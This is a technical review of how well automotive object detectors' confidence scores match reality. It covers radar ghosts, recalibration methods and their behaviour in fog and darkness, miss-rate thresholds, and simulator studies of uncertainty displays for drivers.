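Suppose a wall runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the right of the radar, and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right. A signal that bounces off the wall on the way out and on the way back makes a mirror image of the pedestrian appear 7 metres to the right, 3 metres behind the wall. A signal that bounces off the wall only on the way out or only on the way back travels slightly farther than a direct one, so it produces a ghost about 0.6 metres farther away than the real pedestrian, in the direction of either the pedestrian or the mirror image.

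A pedestrian's radar ghosts, which are detections of the pedestrian at the wrong location, move as the pedestrian walks. If a classifier labels a ghost "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9, it has correctly identified what reflected the signal, but the position is still wrong. Because the score covers only the object's class, even perfect calibration would not reveal the ghost.

Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, recorded pedestrians and cyclists moving near walls, parked cars, a kerb and a guard rail. They trained detectors without labels for ghosts and set the score threshold to best balance precision and recall. Of the false detections that scored high enough to pass this threshold, 36% to 59% were ghosts, depending on the detector and its classes. The share would be lower on ordinary streets, because the team chose the locations for their reflective surfaces.

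The problem looks smaller in an earlier paper from the same group, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2020), where ghosts account for 603 of the 7,668 reflections (8%) that a network wrongly assigned to real objects. But the earlier paper labels only the ghosts whose signal hit the wall in both directions. It also counts single reflections, while the later one counts whole objects. Stray clutter may produce many misclassified reflections that never group into an object, whereas a ghost's reflections arrive together.

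The network in the 2020 paper misclassified about 7% of the ghost reflections as real objects. When it also had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, the figure rose to about 16%. Adding a separate "ghost" class roughly halved these mistakes in that case, but ghosts remained hard to recognise. In the version that distinguished only objects, ghosts and background, 53% of the reflections labelled as ghosts were ghosts, and the network found 56% of all ghosts.

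In one sequence, the network labels a ghost correctly, then as a real object for a single reading, then correctly again. A tracker can smooth out that single error. But if the network consistently mislabels the ghost as real, a simple tracker's confidence in it will become as falsely high as its confidence in the poster, because the ghost moves with the pedestrian for as long as the wall continues.

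A radar can identify some ghosts by their angles. If the signal bounces off a wall only on the way out or only on the way back, it leaves the radar at one angle and returns at another, whereas a direct echo returns at the angle it left. Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, improve a method for detecting this mismatch that had worked poorly with weak signals. Their evidence comes from numerical experiments. The method should also have trouble identifying the pedestrian behind the wall as a ghost, since a signal that bounces off the wall both ways leaves and returns at the same angle.

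*Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) describes how ghost reflections can also overlap a nearby vehicle and make it harder to detect. A change to the radar images used in training reduced misses at close range by 12%.

### Fifty-six reflections of clutter for each real one

Most radar reflections are background, not road users or ghosts. In Kraus and colleagues' 2020 data, about 27 million reflections came from stationary surroundings and measurement errors, and about 485,000 came from pedestrians and cyclists, a ratio of 56 to 1. A network that labeled all of these reflections as background would be right 98% of the time.

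To prevent this, Kraus and colleagues weighted errors on rare classes more heavily during training, in proportion to their rarity. The technique is common, but in theory it inflates the scores. With these weights, the training penalty is lowest when the network multiplies the true odds that a reflection comes from a road user by 56. A reflection with a 50% chance of coming from a road user would then score 0.98, and one with a 10% chance would score 0.86. The weighting would not change the order of the scores. Kraus and colleagues measured precision and recall, not calibration, so the size of the effect in their network is unknown.

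An engineer could divide the odds by 56 again only if the street has the same mix of clutter and road users as the training data, which a street lined with metal poles does not.

Speed is the best cue for separating people from clutter. In the 2021 paper, a network scored 95% for real objects on a measure that combines precision and recall, but about 60% without the speed readings. Everything in Patel and colleagues' scenes stood still, including the pedestrians, so their accuracy figures may be too low for people who are walking. It is not known whether the confidence scores would also be better calibrated for walking people.

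*Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* lists other typical failures. Two pedestrians close together can look like one cyclist, a lorry can split into two smaller objects, and strong echoes from metal poles and high kerbs can mask a real object.

People can't easily check a radar classifier's output by eye. An engineer who sees "pedestrian, 0.90" on a camera image can look for the pedestrian, but a radar spectrum shows only bright patches. To label their recordings, Kraus and colleagues needed camera images, lidar data, satellite positions and a program that calculated where each wall should produce ghosts. Even then, they could not always tell one kind of ghost from another. Labelled radar data are scarce as a result, which limits both training and testing. Labelling errors also affect calibration tests, because a ghost labelled as a real object makes a false detection count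 as correct.

### Imaging radar and fusion since 2025

Newer imaging radars, also called 4D radars, measure height as well as distance, direction and speed, and researchers increasingly combine them with cameras. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a calibration error for object detection on driving data with either an imaging radar or a radar and camera together. Papers on radar classification still tend to emphasise accuracy. *Grid Search and Genetic Algorithm Optimization of Neural Networks*, for example, reports about 97.4% accuracy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but this figure does not show how high the network's scores are when it is wrong.

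The closest work on imaging radar concerns uncertainty about a vehicle's position. In *Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory Prediction and Tracking with 4D Radar*, Kim, Paek and colleagues (2025) ran their detector ten times on each reading, each time with a random part of the network switched off. Detections were often false alarms when the ten resulting boxes disagreed most, though the paper gives only an example of this and no rate.

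They then passed the disagreement to the tracker so that it would give uncertain detections less weight. In their best system, this lowered the overall tracking score slightly, from 0.542 to 0.537. False objects fell from 3,399 to 2,162, and correctly tracked vehicles fell from 11,682 to 10,347. The uncertainty carried some information about which detections were false, but using it removed about as many correctly tracked vehicles as false objects.

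Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, point out that conventional radar detections come without calibrated uncertainty. Their networks estimate the directions of one or two vehicles and how far off each estimate may be. On simulated data, the stated uncertainty was about 4 to 10 degrees in familiar conditions and rose as high as 80 degrees when the signal was badly distorted. Patel and colleagues' classifier lacked this reaction. But the main measure in the comparison cannot show whether the stated uncertainty is right, because it adds that uncertainty to the actual error, and a network could improve its result just by reporting less uncertainty.

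When a system combines radar and camera data, the effect of an inaccurate score depends on the stage at which it combines them. *RadarXFormer* (2026) distinguishes fusion of raw data, of features inside a network, and of finished detections. Combining finished detections relies heavily on each detector being accurate. It also requires accurate scores if the system multiplies odds. Suppose a camera gives a 30% chance that a shape is a pedestrian rather than a post, and the radar classifier scores "pedestrian" at 0.90. Starting from even odds, the combined probability is 0.79. If radar answers with that score are right only 59% of the time, the combined probability should be 0.38.

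*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) converts lidar and camera scores into probabilities for the current conditions, such as day or night, before multiplying them. Radar scores would need the same conversion.

When a single network combines camera and radar features, its score may depend mostly on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) deliberately disturbed the inputs to several such systems and found that changes to the camera image did substantial damage, while changes to the radar data generally did less. A high score from these systems is therefore weak evidence that the radar data supports the camera's detection. The paper recommends that fusion systems explicitly estimate each sensor's reliability.

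*RICCARDO* (Long, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) predicts where radar reflections should fall on an object that the camera has detected, then scores how well the real reflections match. *Wavelet-based Multi-View Fusion of 4D Radar Tensor and Camera* (2025) estimates how unreliable each piece of input is and can lower a detection's score accordingly. This may improve the ranking of detections, but it does not necessarily bring the scores closer to how often the detections are correct. According to *ELMAR* (2025), methods for aligning radar and lidar predictions by their uncertainty are still lacking. In fusion papers such as *RAF* (2026), "calibration" refers to the physical alignment of the sensors.

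Researchers have begun to measure calibration outside driving. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates people's body positions from radar, checks how often the true position falls within the range it predicts and corrects the mismatch. *MUSE* (2026), a network for sensing with millimetre waves, was overconfident on all four of its datasets, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error by 45% to 70%. *MUSE* used a separate correction for each dataset, so this result is closer to Patel and colleagues' test on a familiar scene than to their test on a new one.

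## Can the scores be corrected, and does the correction hold in fog and at night?

Engineers can remove most of the error in a detector's scores without retraining it, if they have labelled data from the conditions in which they will use it. The correction does not recover objects that the detector missed. In fog or darkness, the same correction usually still helps, but less, and a correction fitted on the wrong data can make the scores worse.

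### Three ways to rescale a score

Recalibration runs a trained detector on labelled images kept out of its training, then fits a function that turns its scores into more accurate ones. The simplest version, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number. A program recovers the raw number z behind a score s, divides it by a temperature T, and converts the result back into a score:

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

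new score = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

For a score of 0.95, z is 2.94. At a temperature of 2 it becomes 1.47, and the new score is 0.81. The program sets T to the value that gives the lowest average penalty on the labelled detections. With p as the new score, the penalty is −ln p for a true detection and −ln(1 − p) for a false one.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 from both sides, so at a temperature of 2 a score of 0.20 rises to 0.33. If the detector was already overconfident at 0.20, the correction makes that score worse. Platt scaling avoids this by adding a shift:

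new score = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

A negative b lowers every score. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is zero.

Isotonic regression uses no such formula and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The program sorts the detections from the lowest score to the highest and gives each correct one a 1 and each false one a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the program replaces both with their average. It repeats this, averaging whole groups where necessary, until no value is higher than the next.

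In the street scene, the two lowest-scoring boxes are false and get a corrected score of 0. The cyclist at 0.44 is true and the reflection at 0.55 is false, so both get 0.5. The pedestrian at 0.62 and the poster at 0.71 get 0.5 for the same reason. Every box from 0.77 upwards is true and gets 1. Fitting on so few detections is risky, because the next box that scored 0.77 would be treated as certain to be correct.

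The methods can be compared on the 300 invented detections used earlier to illustrate overconfidence:

| Score | Precision | Temperature (T = 3.24) | Platt (a = 0.96, b = −1.39) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

These are the best settings for each method. Temperature scaling cannot move a score of 0.75 below 0.5, so the lowest group stays too high, and the program lowers the top group too far to compensate. Isotonic regression fits perfectly here but has many more numbers to fit. For ten object classes, Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted 10 numbers for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 1,364 for isotonic regression.

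An older method, histogram binning, groups detections by score and replaces each score with the precision of its group. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) found that methods that fit a formula to the scores, including Platt scaling, consistently outperformed histogram binning on camera detectors.

### Every other 0.95 moves too

At a temperature of 2, every score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, whether the box contains a pedestrian or a poster. The ranking does not improve, and a person looking at two boxes with the same score still cannot tell which is more likely to be a correct detection. Isotonic regression can even give boxes with different scores the same score, as it did for those between 0.44 and 0.71.

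Real detectors show the same limit. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct the scores of a detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street images. Its LaECE0, which compares average scores with average IoUs in groups of boxes, fell from 20.3% to 9.0%. But the average gap between each box's score and its own IoU fell only from 26.0% to 23.7%.

A separate curve for each class can improve the order of a mixed list, though. Suppose again that 400 car detections and 100 pedestrian detections all score 0.80, with a precision of 0.90 for the cars and 0.40 for the pedestrians. The AUROC is 50%, because every pair is a tie. Changing the cars' scores to 0.90 and the pedestrians' to 0.40 raises it to 75%, although two pedestrians with the same original score still tie.

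Engineers also have to move the operating threshold. If they apply a temperature of 2 and leave the threshold at 0.9, they keep only boxes that originally scored above 0.988. To keep the same boxes as before, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.75. Kuzucu and colleagues choose a cut-off for each class before they fit the curves, so that the many low-scoring boxes don't dominate the fit. They then choose a new operating threshold for the corrected scores.

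The result also depends on what the correction is fitted to. On Cityscapes, the uncorrected detector had a D-ECE of 3.2% and a LaECE of 20.8%. Fitting isotonic regression to whether each box was true or false gave 1.5% and 19.6%. Fitting it to how well each box was placed gave 14.2% and 10.4%. The second correction suits a program that uses the boxes, but a driver who read its scores as the chance that something is there would be worse off than with no correction.

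### Calibrating during training

The alternative is to train the detector to give better scores in the first place. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Cal-DETR* because recalibration needs a separate labelled dataset, which many real projects don't have, and because the best temperature depends on the network and the data.

Most training methods add a second penalty to the usual one. In TCD, an early example for detectors, this penalty is the average of two gaps. The first is the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in a batch of training examples. The second is the average difference between a box's score and its IoU, taken over the boxes matched to objects. If the first gap is 0.10 and the second is 0.30, the added penalty is 0.20. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the second gap is never smaller than the corresponding calibration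 error, so reducing the gap to zero would remove the error. They also propose a more direct penalty, their own estimate of the calibration error. BPC raises the scores of accurate predictions and lowers those of inaccurate ones, an approach Popordanoska and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

Cal-DETR changes the raw numbers themselves. It is designed for detectors that refine their predictions through several layers, each of which produces a raw number for each class. Munir and colleagues treat the variance u of these numbers as a measure of uncertainty and multiply the last layer's number by 1 − tanh(u), which is 1 when the layers' numbers are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. A raw number of 2.94 with a variance of 0.05 becomes 2.80, which lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.94. With a variance of 0.5, it becomes 1.58 and the score drops to 0.83. Cal-DETR can therefore change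 how detections rank by score, which temperature scaling cannot do.

During training, the method also blends the raw scores of the objects in an image and softens their labels to match. With three objects and a mixing weight of 0.8, an object's own label counts for 0.8 and the other two for 0.1 each. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) adds a single penalty that covers both the scores of all classes and the position of the box.

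Penalties based on IoU can set misleading target scores for small objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* gives the example of a person 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels high. If the predicted box is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 pixel vertically, its IoU is 0.30, so the penalty pushes the score towards 0.30 even though the detector has found the person. The paper replaces IoU with a measure that falls more gradually with distance and gives this box 0.87.

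Three-dimensional boxes have a similar problem. When Beemelmanns and colleagues added TCD to their camera and lidar detectors, the D-ECE rose from 8.6% to 9.6% for the camera and from 15.5% to 18.2% for the lidar. They attribute the increase to the IoU, which drops so sharply in three dimensions that small objects often have little or no overlap with their boxes. Cal-DETR raised the camera detector's D-ECE slightly, to 9.3%, and left the lidar detector's about the same.

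### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five of them score an object at 0.95 and a sixth scores it at 0.35, the average is 0.85, and the disagreement is also a warning. A version that needs less computation runs one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time.

Averaging is easy for classifiers, because all the networks score the same classes for the same picture. Detectors return different lists of boxes, so a program must first match the boxes that refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes of the same class, dropped any box that only one network had produced, and averaged the rest. With six networks, the D-ECE was 9.1% for the camera and 16.0% for the lidar, slightly worse than for a single uncorrected network. The camera's mean average precision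 also fell, from 38% to 33%.

They attribute this to the grouping step, which merged neighbouring objects in street scenes with rows of traffic cones and barriers. Using twelve networks instead of six didn't help. The result is weak evidence about ensembles in sparser scenes, but six networks need six times the computing power of one, which is hard to justify in a car without a clear benefit.

### Recalibration against training

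Munir and colleagues report that training methods beat the recalibration methods they had been compared with. Kuzucu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later. They tested both kinds on the same detector, Deformable DETR, and these are the LaECE0 errors on Cityscapes:

| Method | Clear | Simulated fog | Otherwise corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 20.3% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
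| TCD (training) | 16.8% | 24.4% | 23.2% |
| BPC (training) | 23.8% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| Cal-DETR (training) | 21.3% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 11.3% | 17.7% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0% | 10.0% | 16.4% |

In clear weather, the error after isotonic regression was little more than half that of the best training method. Two of the three training methods did worse than an ordinary detector with uncorrected scores.

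The studies disagree largely because the earlier ones used temperature scaling with one temperature for all classes and fitted it on a different dataset from the one they tested on. Even when fitted on matching data, this method left the error on Cityscapes at 20.9%. Removing low-scoring boxes before fitting and giving each class its own temperature reduced the error to 12.7%, and adding a shift, as Platt scaling does, reduced it further to 9.6%.

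The choice of images used to fit the correction can matter even more. On COCO's everyday photographs, the uncorrected detector had a D-ECE of 12.8% and Cal-DETR had 8.7%. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 1.3% when Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it on other COCO images. When they fitted it on photographs from another collection, the error was 14.2%, worse than with no correction.

They also fitted corrections on BDD100K, a set of American driving images, and applied them to the German streets of Cityscapes. Isotonic regression gave a D-ECE of 6.1%, worse than the uncorrected detector's 3.5% and the 1.4% or less achieved when the correction was fitted on matching data. Platt scaling did much better, at 2.7%. It has only two numbers to fit, so it probably picked up fewer peculiarities of the American data. Both versions also used thresholds tuned on the American images, which raised the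 detection error by more than 3 points.

Fitting the correction on poorly matched data does less harm when the score is meant to reflect how accurately the box is placed. Isotonic regression fitted for that purpose on the American images still cut the LaECE0 on Cityscapes from 20.3% to 10.5%, nearly as much as fitting it on matching data did. Much of that error came from loosely fitting boxes, which may be about as loose on both continents.

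Kuzucu and colleagues tested recalibration under favourable conditions, because their fitting and test images were random halves of the same set of 500 Cityscapes images. A carmaker could not match its fitting data so closely to every road. But recalibration needed only 250 labelled images, while methods that improve calibration during training need a new detector every time. Engineers can also recalibrate a detector that was trained for calibration.

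The question is still open for image classifiers. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) fitted the correction and the network together on the training data, without a separate labelled set. This generally matched or beat fitting the same correction afterwards, with one notable exception. The result may not carry over to detectors, which also have to place boxes and discard thousands of candidates.

### From clear weather to fog and darkness

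The corrections in the Cityscapes table were fitted on clear images and not refitted for the other columns. Isotonic regression still worked well in fog, reducing the error from 18.5% to 10.0%. Under the other kinds of image damage, it reduced the error by only 5 percentage points, compared with 11 in clear weather. Fog may be easier because the hardest objects drop out of the list of detections, as with the uncorrected scores. The correction left the detection error in fog almost unchanged.

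Beemelmanns and colleagues provide the closest test for driving systems. For their camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes, they fitted corrections on the 40% of the validation recordings that they had left out of the test. With a separate curve for each class, the D-ECE was:

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
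| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Density-aware isotonic | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

With isotonic regression, corruption more than doubled the camera detector's remaining calibration error and nearly quadrupled the lidar detector's. Even so, with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, both detectors were better calibrated under corruption than they had been in normal conditions without correction. The radar corrections that Patel and colleagues learned in one scene also lost accuracy in another.

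The paper describes recalibrated scores under corruption as close to uncalibrated ones, which is more pessimistic than these figures support. The description is accurate for the camera with one curve for all classes, where isotonic regression reduced the error only from 13.0% to 12.0%. But separate curves for each class removed over 40% of the camera's error and two thirds of the lidar's.

### Correcting unfamiliar objects more

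An ordinary correction adjusts a score of 0.95 by the same amount in fog as in sunshine. Beemelmanns and colleagues propose a density-aware method that also accounts for how similar the object is to those the network was trained on.

Their detectors represent each candidate object internally as a list of 256 numbers. They fitted a statistical model to the lists of true detections from the training data. For a new detection, the model calculates how common such a list was in training, and a program compares this with the average on the data used for recalibration. In the temperature version, the result changes the temperature for that one detection:

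T for this detection = T × (1 + γ × tanh(k × d))

Here d is how far the detection's familiarity lies from the average, k is a fitted number, and γ limits how much the temperature can change. Beemelmanns and colleagues set γ to 0.2, which caps the change at 20%. If the ordinary temperature is 2, a score of 0.95 can become anything from 0.77 to 0.86 instead of always 0.81. The isotonic version has no such limit. It adds the weighted familiarity to the score and fits the curve to the sum.

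Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can rank one of two detections with the same score above the other. But under corruption it improved on ordinary isotonic regression by only about 0.2 points for each sensor. A simpler statistical model that runs about 15 times faster barely improved the camera's result, leaving it at 7.4%.

The averages also hide results in both directions. These are the D-ECEs for single kinds of damage:

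| | Isotonic | Density-aware isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, fog | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Camera, darkness | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Camera, snow | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Lidar, fog | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Lidar, snow | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| Lidar, missing beams | 8.6% | 6.8% |

In fog, the paper's method was worse than ordinary recalibration for both sensors on this measure, although the paper states that the method consistently does better under corruption. The method did help in fog on LaECE, the error measure that includes box placement, which fell from 23.8% to 21.8% for the camera. In simulated darkness it helped on both measures, but a real night also has glare from headlights and reflections on wet roads.

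The method helped more where the ordinary correction was crude. With one isotonic curve for all classes, it lowered the lidar's error in normal conditions from 9.9% to 5.2%, perhaps because the 256 numbers also indicate the class. It also helped when the camera detector trained and recalibrated in Boston was tested in Singapore, where the error was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version.

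Estimates of position error were harder to correct in the new city, Singapore. Beemelmanns and colleagues rescaled the camera detector's predicted uncertainty for each class, which reduced the average gap between expected and actual coverage from 4.4 to 1.7 points in normal conditions. In Singapore, the gap fell only from 10.1 to 8.6 points, or to 8.4 with the density-aware version.

### Setting a limit on misses

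Conformal risk control limits missed objects without requiring calibrated scores. Engineers choose the share of objects they are willing to let the detector miss, and a program finds the highest score threshold that keeps the average share missed within that limit.

For each of n labelled images, the program calculates the share of real objects that have no matching detection above the threshold. It averages these shares to get R, and accepts the threshold if

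n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the budget. The second term allows for a new image in which the detector misses everything. With 100 images and a budget of 20%, R may be at most 19.2%. With 1,000 images, it may be 19.9%. If a threshold of 0.30 misses 27% of the objects on average in the 100 images, 0.15 misses 21% and 0.08 misses 19%, the program picks 0.08.

The method guarantees that the expected miss share in a new image is no more than the budget. The guarantee is an average over images, so a detector can meet it while missing far more than 20% of the pedestrians if it finds nearly all the cars. It also assumes that the new image and the labelled ones are like random draws from the same set. Weather breaks this assumption, because a car that enters fog may stay in it for an hour.

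*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a student preprint, tested confidence thresholds intended to keep missed objects to 20%, using YOLOv8x, a camera detector trained on COCO. With a threshold set on clear days in the BDD100K driving dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. In DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real photographs of traffic in bad weather, it missed 25% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all weather.

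Setting a separate threshold for each condition restored the budget, but it let through far more false detections at night than in bad weather. The detector returned between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image in DAWN's fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night in BDD100K. A display with 117 false boxes in one image would be useless to a driver. YOLOv8x was trained on everyday photographs, so a detector trained on night-time driving would probably meet the budget with fewer false detections.

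Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera, but the methods they used could not reliably detect fog. The detector also missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when they kept every box that scored above 0.001, so a limit of 10% missed objects was impossible to meet.

### How many false detections is one miss worth?

With conformal risk control, engineers set the level of misses but not the number of false detections. Taylor and colleagues propose that engineers instead set λ, the number of false detections they would accept to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that a particular box contains a real object.

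If the system keeps the box, it adds a false detection with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it discards the box, it misses an object with probability p, and each miss costs as much as λ false detections, so the expected cost is λp. Keeping the box is at least as good when

1 − p ≤ λp

Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ p(1 + λ), so the rule is to keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ).

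If a miss is as bad as a false detection, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At a λ of 3 the threshold is 0.25, at 10 it is 0.09, and at 100 it is 0.01. If the scores in the street scene were calibrated, the cyclist at 0.44 would be discarded at a λ of 1 and kept at a λ of 2. Engineers who choose the threshold with the highest F1 score (the best balance of precision and recall) are also choosing a λ, perhaps without knowing it. For this detector, that λ was about 1.8, meaning a missed person counts as less than twice as bad as a false detection.

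The rule needs calibrated probabilities. In the example of the 300 detections, the 100 scored 0.75 were correct only 40% of the time. At a λ of 1, the rule would keep them all because 0.75 is above 0.5. Keeping them would produce 60 false detections, while discarding them would produce 40 misses. The derivation also assumes that no other box covers the same object and that every miss is equally bad. Engineers could relax the second assumption by using a higher λ for pedestrians than for traffic cones.

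To estimate p, Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, on 3.34 million boxes from BDD100K. It uses the score, the box's size and position, its overlap with higher-scoring boxes, and data from inside the detector. On other BDD100K images, its average calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. But the training data had about 150 boxes per image, most of them presumably with almost no chance of being real. If the test images were similar, the model could have a small average error just by giving those boxes a probability near zero, even if its estimates for the rest were poor.

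On DAWN's fog photographs, the probabilities were too low. At a λ of 10 the threshold is 9.1%, but 17% of the boxes with probabilities near that value were real. The system should therefore have kept some boxes just below the threshold, and it would miss more objects in fog than its λ implies. Taylor and colleagues plan to test a separate correction for each condition, which would again require labelled images of fog.

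## Do people drive or supervise better when shown confidence?

Drivers in simulators mostly do better when a display shows how well the automation is working. In three studies, they took over faster or kept further from a crash than drivers without the display. But the experimenters had scripted the confidence, and it described the whole system rather than single objects, such as the pedestrian scored 0.90. Researchers who showed people the output of real detection networks asked them to rate the car but did not measure how they would act in it.

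### Looking away more and reacting sooner

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 drivers ride in a simulated automated car through snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel showing how able the car was to keep driving itself. According to a summary by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars could spend more time on other tasks, yet took over faster than drivers without them.

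Those two findings are compatible if the bars helped people judge when it was safe to look away. Suppose a drive has five easy minutes and one dangerous minute. A driver who watches the road only during the dangerous minute looks away 83% of the time and misses nothing important, while a driver who watches half the time at random looks away less but misses, on average, half of the dangerous minute.

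Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used one symbol instead of seven levels. Drivers in a simulator worked on other tasks while the instrument panel showed a stylised, uncertain-looking face in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers with this display had a longer time to collision (the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction). They also knew more about what was happening around the car and how the system could fail.

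### A heartbeat for the car

Kunze and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, with 34 people in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while participants searched for target shapes on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility in four steps, from 1,006 metres down to 91. For one group, an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel quickened as the fog thickened, from 50 beats per minute to 140, and the panel flashed red for half a second at each increase. The heartbeat represented the whole system's uncertainty, and a script tied it to the visibility, so it was never wrong.

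The fog was thickest in the last 40 seconds. The car then signaled the driver to take over, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

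The heartbeat group had a longer time to collision and swerved less sharply. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The reported statistics are consistent with a true gain in time to collision of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. The difference in the third row could easily be due to chance.

Since both groups reacted about equally fast, the benefit probably came from what the drivers already knew. At 70 mph, a car covers about 220 metres in 7 seconds, so the stopped vehicle was still hidden in the fog when the request came. But a driver who had been watching the road could have noticed the car on the right and known not to swerve into its path.

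The eye-tracking data support this explanation. When the fog thickened, the share of time the heartbeat group spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share they spent looking at the tablet fell by the same amount. The other group could see the same fog but did not significantly change where they looked. Kunze and colleagues also froze the simulation midway, blanked the screens and asked what was around the car. The heartbeat group gave more correct answers (p = 0.037), but the test treated several answers from one person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

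The display also had drawbacks. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it instead of the road or the tablet. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear weather, reported more effort, and disliked having to check the display constantly. The quickening heartbeat did not seem to make them nervous, as their own heart rates were no higher than the other group's.

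No group got a plain warning to look up, so it is unclear whether drivers needed a measure of confidence. A red flash alone might have worked as well. Drivers could also check the heartbeat against the view through the windscreen. A low score for a child half hidden between parked cars is harder to check, so drivers may respond to it differently.

### Moving the display off the dashboard

Putting the information where the driver is already looking can avoid the extra glances. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) designed overlays on the road ahead, with separate ones for the car's uncertainty about steering and speed. They tested 11 ways of showing three levels of uncertainty, including size, colour and flashing. Forty-six people sorted pictures of the overlays on a computer screen, without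 driving. On a scale where 1 means that people always chose the same order, changes of hue scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, while changing the position of the steering overlay scored only 0.57.

Participants sorted the pictures by urgency, because people in pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The results therefore show which colours look urgent. They do not show that anyone reads a colour as the chance that the car is wrong. (The paper also states that Beller's uncertain face lowered the time to collision, which is the reverse of what Beller and colleagues found.)

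A display can also show uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision. *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays* (Kunze, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulator study in which 25 people answered questions on a tablet while a strip of 77 small lights glowed on top of the centre console. They had to tell apart four levels of each signal without looking straight at the strip. They could distinguish the levels of position, pulse rate and hue, but barely those of brightness, and they mixed up half of the levels of movement speed. Pulsing was the most disruptive, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and hue the least, at 2.2. Hue also made the most sense to them as a sign of uncertainty. Again, nobody had to take over driving.

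In a doctoral thesis, Kunze concludes that telling drivers about uncertainty helps, but that a visual display lessens the benefit. Kunze adds that workload needs particular attention when the display shows the car's functions separately. Kunze and colleagues later combined a light strip with a vibrating seat. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) report in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* that this combination let people pay more attention to the road.

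Other groups have also had good results without numbers or dashboard symbols. Figalová, Chuang and colleagues tested a light that showed how reliable the automated system was, and their paper's title states the result: *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023), 34 people received visual, audio or vibration cues about how safely the car could drive in critical situations. In those situations, they turned to their other task less often than people who received no confidence information.

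### Confidence in one prediction

The displays described so far mostly concerned the car as a whole. *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022) tested confidence in a single prediction about what a pedestrian would do. A simulated car showed 49 participants whether it was going to stop or drive on, and they could enter their own decision. When the car also showed a confidence value, participants took longer to decide, and they took longest when the value was low.

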